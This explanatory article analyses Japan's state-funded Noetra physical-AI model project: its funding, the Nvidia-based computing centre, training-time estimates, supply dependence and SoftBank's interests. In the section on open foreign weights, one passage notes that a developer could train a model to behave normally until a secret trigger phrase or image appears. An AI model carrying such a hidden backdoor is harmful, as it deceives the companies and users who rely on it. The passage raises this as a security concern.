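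Profit could move from robot makers to the software company. If the best control model ran only on its developer's servers, the developer could charge for every hour a robot worked. Nvidia gives its models away, but they run best on its own hardware, as The Next Web notes. Robot makers that have spent decades developing their own control systems could end up supplying interchangeable robot arms.

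Noetra gives robot makers that build on its weights some protection against a supplier raising its prices or withdrawing its model. NEDO will hold the rights to the Noetra model, and according to its project summary, the work to publish and spread the results will continue after the project ends. Noetra also leaves the control model to others, so Fanuc and Yaskawa can each develop their own and keep it closed. This is probably their best reason to support a base model, and they would have had much less reason to support the machine-controlling model that the press described in April.

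The protection is incomplete because their competitors can use the same weights. A startup could use them to build a control model that works with every make of robot arm, and the AI Robot Association already plans an open-source one for 2027. Fanuc and Yaskawa would then have to compete on their strengths of precision, durability and repairs, and also on price, where Chinese makers are strong.

Machine-tool makers have less to fear from software. A lathe's accuracy comes from its frame, its bearings and the way it compensates for heat, and no AI model can make a poor lathe precise. Their risk is that automation will let customers do the same work with fewer machines. If a robot lets a lathe run 16 hours a day instead of eight, a factory needs only two lathes to do the work of four. DMG Mori, Okuma and Yamazaki Mazak would then need customers to take on more work, or would have to earn more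 from each machine by selling the robot and software with it.

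## Money, computers and dependence on foreign suppliers

Noetra can offer its weights to robot makers and other Japanese companies because the state is paying for the training. METI has set aside ¥387.3 billion for fiscal 2026 and up to ¥1 trillion for the five years to March 2031. The first year's money is more than half the size of Japan's 2025 market for AI infrastructure, according to IDC.

### A ceiling of ¥1 trillion

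The ¥1 trillion is a maximum. Under NEDO's basic plan, a committee of outside experts reviews the released models' performance and technical progress in Japan and abroad every fiscal year, then decides whether the project should continue. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, also reports that later funding depends on progress.

The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* gives a slightly different account, in which the first two years of funding are fixed and the yearly reviews determine only later funding. Both accounts could be true if Noetra's first contract covers two years, but the basic plan makes no exception for the second year.

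The difference matters because much of the money comes early. Fiscal 2026 accounts for 39% of the ceiling, and IDC expects most of that to go on building the computing centre. Noetra will probably have spent most of the hardware budget by the time the committee can judge a model trained there. The committee could still stop the project, but the state would then have a very expensive data centre and no model to train in it.

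The first ¥387.3 billion comes from Japan's green transition bonds, which the government plans to repay from future charges on carbon emissions. This helps explain why so much of NEDO's plan for a robot model is about saving energy.

### Why NEDO pays for all of it

NEDO is commissioning the work, although press reports often call the money aid or a subsidy. A Japanese subsidy usually covers part of a project's cost, and the company pays the rest, hoping to earn it back. With a commission, the agency pays for the work and has more say over the results, which is consistent with NEDO's decision to hold the rights to the model.

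NEDO gives two main reasons. First, a competitive model needs a very large number of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), and no private Japanese company is likely to pay for them by itself. Second, there may be no market for the model. NEDO says this depends heavily on outside events, such as foreign governments applying their trade controls beyond their own borders.

Few customers will pay much for a Japanese model while good foreign ones are easy to get. If a foreign government cut off access, nearly everyone would want a Japanese model, but building one would take years. NEDO's funding is in effect insurance against losing that access. Private investors have little reason to finance a product that might sell only in a crisis.

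It is less clear who will own the chips. Under NEDO's usual rules, equipment that a contractor buys with commission money belongs to NEDO. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that the government will buy the chips from Nvidia with state funds. The Next Web points out that Nvidia's announcement instead describes a facility that Noetra is establishing, and that this affects who bears the risk. The risks include the centre opening late and the chips losing value quickly.

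Nobody has published a price for the chips. Dividing the first year's ¥387.3 billion by the planned 27,500 chips gives about ¥14 million ($87,000) per chip. That amount would also have to cover the building, network, cooling and Noetra's other costs that year.

### The much larger national forecasts

Politicians and companies have also quoted far larger sums, which are not part of Noetra's budget:

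| Figure | What it counts | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| ¥387.3 billion | State money for FRONTia in fiscal 2026 | METI |
| Up to ¥1 trillion | State money for FRONTia over five years | METI |
| ¥10.5 trillion | Public and private investment in physical AI by 2040 | Asia Times |
| ¥80 trillion | Public and private investment in physical AI, including semiconductors, by fiscal 2040 | Prime Minister Takaichi |
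| $133 billion | The market opportunity if Japan wins over 30% of the AI robotics market in 2040 | Nvidia |

GENIAC quotes Takaichi's forecast from the July launch. If the definitions otherwise match, the ¥80 trillion includes the ¥10.5 trillion reported in Asia Times, and chips account for the rest, almost ¥70 trillion. Both figures include money that companies may never spend.

IDC expects Japan's commercial market for humanoid robots to grow from ¥14.2 billion in 2027 to a little over ¥47 billion in 2030. Even the 2030 figure is less than a quarter of what the state could spend on FRONTia in an average year. Humanoids are only a small part of robotics, but the comparison shows that the state is investing far ahead of demand.

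### The planned computing centre

Noetra's centre is to have 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, 13,750 Vera processors and 140 megawatts of capacity, according to NVIDIA (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* notes that the GPUs come in racks of 72, so Noetra will need 382. The 140 megawatts works out at about 5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power for everything else in the building.

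At full power, the centre would use 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. At ¥20 per kilowatt-hour, this would cost about ¥25 billion a year, or ¥70 billion in total by March 2031. At roughly Japan's current average emissions per kilowatt-hour, it would also emit about half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The project is paid for with green bonds, but it would reduce emissions only if the model saved more than that elsewhere.

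Construction is due to start in April 2027 and operation in June 2028, according to the joint release by Noetra and its core members. NEDO's interim target is to have the omni-modal model ready by March 2029, about nine months after operation begins. Noetra will therefore have to train its earlier models, and do much of the research for the omni-modal one, on other computers.

The release does not name the "Japan-based providers" whose computers Noetra will use at first. Candidates include SoftBank, GMO Internet, Highreso, KDDI, Rutilea and Sakura Internet, which NVIDIA (2024) listed as Japanese cloud companies building services on its chips.

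The site is unconfirmed. 台灣產經新聞網 reports that the chips will go to Sakai, a city next to Osaka, but neither Nvidia's announcement nor the joint release gives a location. Sakai is plausible because SoftBank agreed in 2025 to buy part of a former Sharp display factory there, for a data centre of about 150 megawatts. But KDDI also has a data centre in Sakai, so the outlet could have mixed up different projects.

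*SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone* (Tu, 2026) describes the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn as a likely infrastructure partner. Foxconn controls Sharp and builds servers with Nvidia's chips, so it would be an obvious choice for a centre in Sakai, but this evidence is also only indirect.

The chips will no longer be new when the centre opens. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, and KDDI plans to install Rubin chips in Sakai in fiscal 2027, according to クラウド Watch's *KDDI、大阪堺データセンターの推論環境にAIモデルを拡充、2027年度には「NVIDIA HGX Rubin NVL8」を導入* (2026).

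### How long training would take

Neither Nvidia nor Noetra has said how long it would take to train a model on this machine. A common rule gives a rough answer:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Many large models consist of parts called experts and use just a few of them for each token, so the rule counts only active parameters.

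Suppose Noetra trains a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, training takes

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

If it uses only 50 billion at a time, training takes

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

Nvidia specifies about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs training with 8-bit numbers (FP8), so all 382 racks together would reach 4.6 × 10²⁰. This is consistent with IDC's figure of "at least 30 times" the speed of ABCI 3.0, AIST's supercomputer, at the same precision. ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 older Nvidia chips with a combined speed of about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, so IDC's minimum is 3.6 × 10²⁰.

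Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At an assumed efficiency of 30%, the machine would do

4.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ useful operations per day

The table uses the same efficiency for two smaller machines. In 2025, SoftBank started running a cluster of about 4,000 Blackwell chips, the generation before Rubin.

| Machine | 50 billion active parameters | One trillion active parameters |
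|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0, all of it | 19 days | About a year |
| 4,000 Blackwell chips | 13 days | 8 to 9 months |
| Noetra's planned centre | 12 hours | 10 days |

At 15% efficiency, all these times would double. Even then, Noetra could train a trillion-parameter text model on rented computers if the model used only a small part of its parameters for each token. The reasoning model therefore doesn't have to wait for the new centre. A model that used all its parameters for each token would be a poor choice before 2028, because one failed run could waste most of a year.

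The nine months before March 2029 also look long enough for several full training runs if the whole machine works from the start. Nvidia says the centre will support trillion-parameter models "as the AI factory expands", so Noetra may install the racks in stages. With only a quarter of the racks, the ten-day run would take 40 days. New machines of this size also tend to have many faults in their first months.

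The calculation covers a single run on text, and video needs far more computing. If a model takes in one image per second and turns each into 256 tokens, an hour of video contains about 0.9 million tokens. A hundred million hours would be 92 trillion tokens, and a model with a trillion active parameters would need about 46 days to train on them. One image per second is too slow to show how a casting slips out of a gripper, and at ten per second, training would take more than a year.

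Developers typically use much of their computing for experiments, abandoned runs and further training by trial and error. Noetra also needs computing to generate synthetic data for other companies. But for the first models, Noetra is more likely to run short of good data and experienced engineers than of computing. Faster chips won't produce 20 trillion tokens of useful text or show whether a model that passes a reasoning test is a good base for a robot.

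### Tamba's case for a Japanese model

Asia Times reports that Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, worries that a sudden cut-off from foreign language models could stop a production line, and that using them could accidentally leak confidential data abroad. Both problems become more serious as businesses use AI for more of their work. An office loses some time if a chatbot stops working, but a factory whose robots all depend on one model could lose a day's output.

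Tamba told Reuters that the venture was a last chance for Japan to matter in the next wave of AI, according to Stan. The reasoning is that Japan largely missed the race for language models, but robots are at an earlier stage and Japan still makes large numbers of them.

That would be a good reason to start now, but it also makes Noetra's timetable look slow. The omni-modal model is not due until March 2029, and other developers will then need time to build control models on it. Noetra will be too late if the market settles before 2029. If the market is still open to newcomers in 2031, then 2026 was not the last chance to start. The plan works best if the leading robot models stay unreliable for several more years but improve soon afterwards.

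At the launch, Tamba spoke of giving the world a "third option" besides American and Chinese AI, according to 台灣產經新聞網. That aim is hard to reconcile with NEDO's plan to publish the weights within Japan. A factory in Vietnam or Poland might benefit from the model through a Japanese robot, but it could not simply download the model.

NEDO also argues that Japan has more reason than most countries to want AI that uses less electricity, because it produces little of its own energy. If Japanese companies keep building on foreign models, it says, the energy use of their AI will depend partly on foreign developers' business strategies and on energy conditions in those developers' countries. For example, a developer with cheap electricity may prefer a slightly better model to one that costs half as much to run.

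The concern about energy use is reasonable, but addressing it doesn't require training a large model from scratch. Distillation can produce a more energy-efficient model from a foreign one, if the licence permits it, and foreign developers also want to cut their electricity bills. The argument for training from scratch would be stronger if NEDO had published an energy target that existing open models fail to meet.

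### American chips and open foreign weights

Noetra's model will depend on an American supplier, Nvidia, which is to provide the GPUs, processors, network and design for the data centre. Preferred Networks develops its own chips, but Noetra has announced no plan to train on them.

An existing machine would not stop just because its supplier was no longer allowed to sell to Japan. What a cut-off would do depends on what Japan has already received:

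| Foreign supply | Effect of a sudden cut-off | Effect after a few years |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the supplier's servers | Work that depends on it stops | Users have had to switch to another model |
| Weights that a company has downloaded | Almost none | The company misses newer versions |
| Nvidia chips already in Noetra's centre | Almost none | Chips wear out, and Noetra can't buy faster ones |
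| Nvidia chips that Noetra hasn't received | Noetra has to keep renting | The omni-modal model is late or smaller |

Noetra is therefore most exposed to a cut-off of Nvidia chips between now and June 2028. After that, its dependence on Nvidia will resemble a factory's dependence on foreign model weights it has already downloaded, because a cut-off would cause a slow decline in both cases. If that risk is acceptable for chips, it is hard to see why it would not be for models.

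Japanese companies can already run foreign models in Japan. KDDI said in October that it would add Gemma and other open-weight models to its Sakai data centre from December, according to クラウド Watch. Google's closed Gemini model was already available there. Both of Tamba's practical worries apply much less to a company that runs an open model in such a data centre.

Supporters of a domestic model have four good replies, though none settles the matter.

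Licences can restrict what companies do with a model's weights. Google's terms for Gemma 3 let Google restrict uses that break its rules. Other open models have fewer conditions. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, for example, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable for users who follow its terms. Noetra's licence does not exist yet and may be stricter than these.

Security is harder to check because a developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase or image appears, and buyers might never find the trigger among billions of parameters. Noetra will know what it trained its model on, but the companies that receive the weights will have to trust Noetra. If Noetra trains on the outputs of foreign models, it could also pass on some of their faults.

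Developing engineers' skills is probably the best reason to train a model in Japan. Engineers who only fine-tune foreign models learn little about preparing trillions of tokens or fixing a failing training run on thousands of chips. IDC considers Noetra's technical leadership solid because it includes some of the few people in Japan who can build a foundation model from scratch. But engineers could learn many of the same skills by training smaller models, for far less than ¥1 trillion.

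For robot makers, the most important argument for a Japanese model is control over later versions. A robot may stay in a factory for 15 years, and a foreign developer can stop publishing its weights at any time, as Physical Intelligence has done with its newest models. The Noetra model could protect Japanese companies against this if the state keeps paying for new versions after March 2031, which it has not promised to do.

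Open foreign weights therefore resolve most of Tamba's worries about today's factories, but not the worry about what will be available in the 2030s. Noetra's model is worth having as insurance only if it is good enough to replace the foreign ones. If it fails twice as often, a factory that has to switch to it in an emergency will lose much of the benefit.

### Supporters and critics

The best-known supporters spoke at the government's own launch event. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, called physical AI a battle that Japan must not lose, but conceded that Japan still struggles to compete with the most advanced models. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio sent video messages. According to GENIAC, both praised Japan's strength in robotics and manufacturing, but neither appears to have assessed Noetra's plan or its cost.

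Jensen Huang announced at the same event that Nvidia would supply a complete platform for the project, which will earn Nvidia money regardless of the model's quality.

Outside commentators are more divided. Asia Times writes that "another Japanese industry-bureaucracy combine" would deserve a lot of scepticism, but finds the work of Sakana AI and Preferred Networks encouraging. Both companies have invested in Noetra, so their work is partly an argument for it. But Sakana AI's Fugu service also shows a much cheaper way to avoid depending on a single supplier, which is to coordinate other developers' language models.

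The Next Web finds the focus on robots more plausible than an attempt to build a leading general AI lab. It also credits Japan with having a named operator and funding for the first stage, while Europe's programme for large computing centres keeps being delayed. Its main objection is that Japan, without much debate, chose one American company to supply all the hardware. Stan doubts that Japan will deliver, noting that many national AI schemes have raised money but failed to produce something that works.

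IDC's Japanese analyst places the arrangement somewhere between independence and subordination, and thinks neither the praise for an all-Japanese achievement nor the complaints about a single supplier address the main issue. The analyst warns that using Nvidia's technology could increase the dependence, but sees a greater danger in Noetra's own investors. They may withhold their confidential data, or each may ask for a model that suits its own products, which would make the result "optimal for no one".

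This is the most useful of the criticisms because outsiders can partly test it before the new centre opens. IDC suggests looking at what Noetra leaves out of the reasoning model. A narrow first model that does a few things well would be a good sign. A long list of features for steel, drugs, banking and construction would suggest that the investors are getting their way.

### What SoftBank could earn

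SoftBank rents out computing power, so it could benefit from Noetra without ever selling a product based on the model. If Noetra rents computing power from SoftBank before 2028, SoftBank will be its investor, its supplier and a source of its engineers. Noetra's president is also a former SoftBank executive. Noetra has not named its computing providers, so there is no evidence yet that it has favoured SoftBank.

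The rent would be a modest income for a company of SoftBank's size. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting 4,000 chips would cost about ¥17 billion a year, while SoftBank Corp.'s annual revenue is more than ¥6 trillion. SoftBank could earn more if the new centre goes to its Sakai site, because it might then also provide the building, the power connection and the staff.

The demand for computing that follows the model could be worth more. Companies that receive free weights still need computers to fine-tune and run them, and SoftBank is already trying to win such customers. On 13 July, it announced a trial in which Yaskawa used SoftBank's GPU cloud to develop a system for handling flexible objects, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンクと安川電機、フィジカルAIの開発基盤に「AIデータセンター GPUクラウド」を活用した実証を実施* (2026). SoftBank's *Building for the AI Era* (2026) describes an AI data centre that the company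 is also building in Hokkaido.

KDDI has much the same interest, since its research subsidiary invested in Noetra and KDDI rents out computing capacity in Sakai. Both benefit when more companies want to run their models in Japan.

But SoftBank's larger AI projects are in the United States. SoftBank Corp. and its parent, SoftBank Group, planned to set up a company there, SB Neo, to rent out AI computing from fiscal 2027 (Chiang, *SoftBank targets AI cloud market with 10GW US rental plan*, 2026). SB Energy, another SoftBank company, is to build and own a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will lease for ten years. The centre is to have eight gigawatts of computing capacity (Axios, *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*, 2026), 57 times the capacity of Noetra's planned centre.

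The SoftBank companies can therefore make money whether Japanese factories choose a domestic model or an American one. SoftBank Corp. can still be a good partner, since it has more experience with large clusters than most of the other investors. But NEDO would be wise to ask for competing offers whenever Noetra rents computers, and to publish the price.
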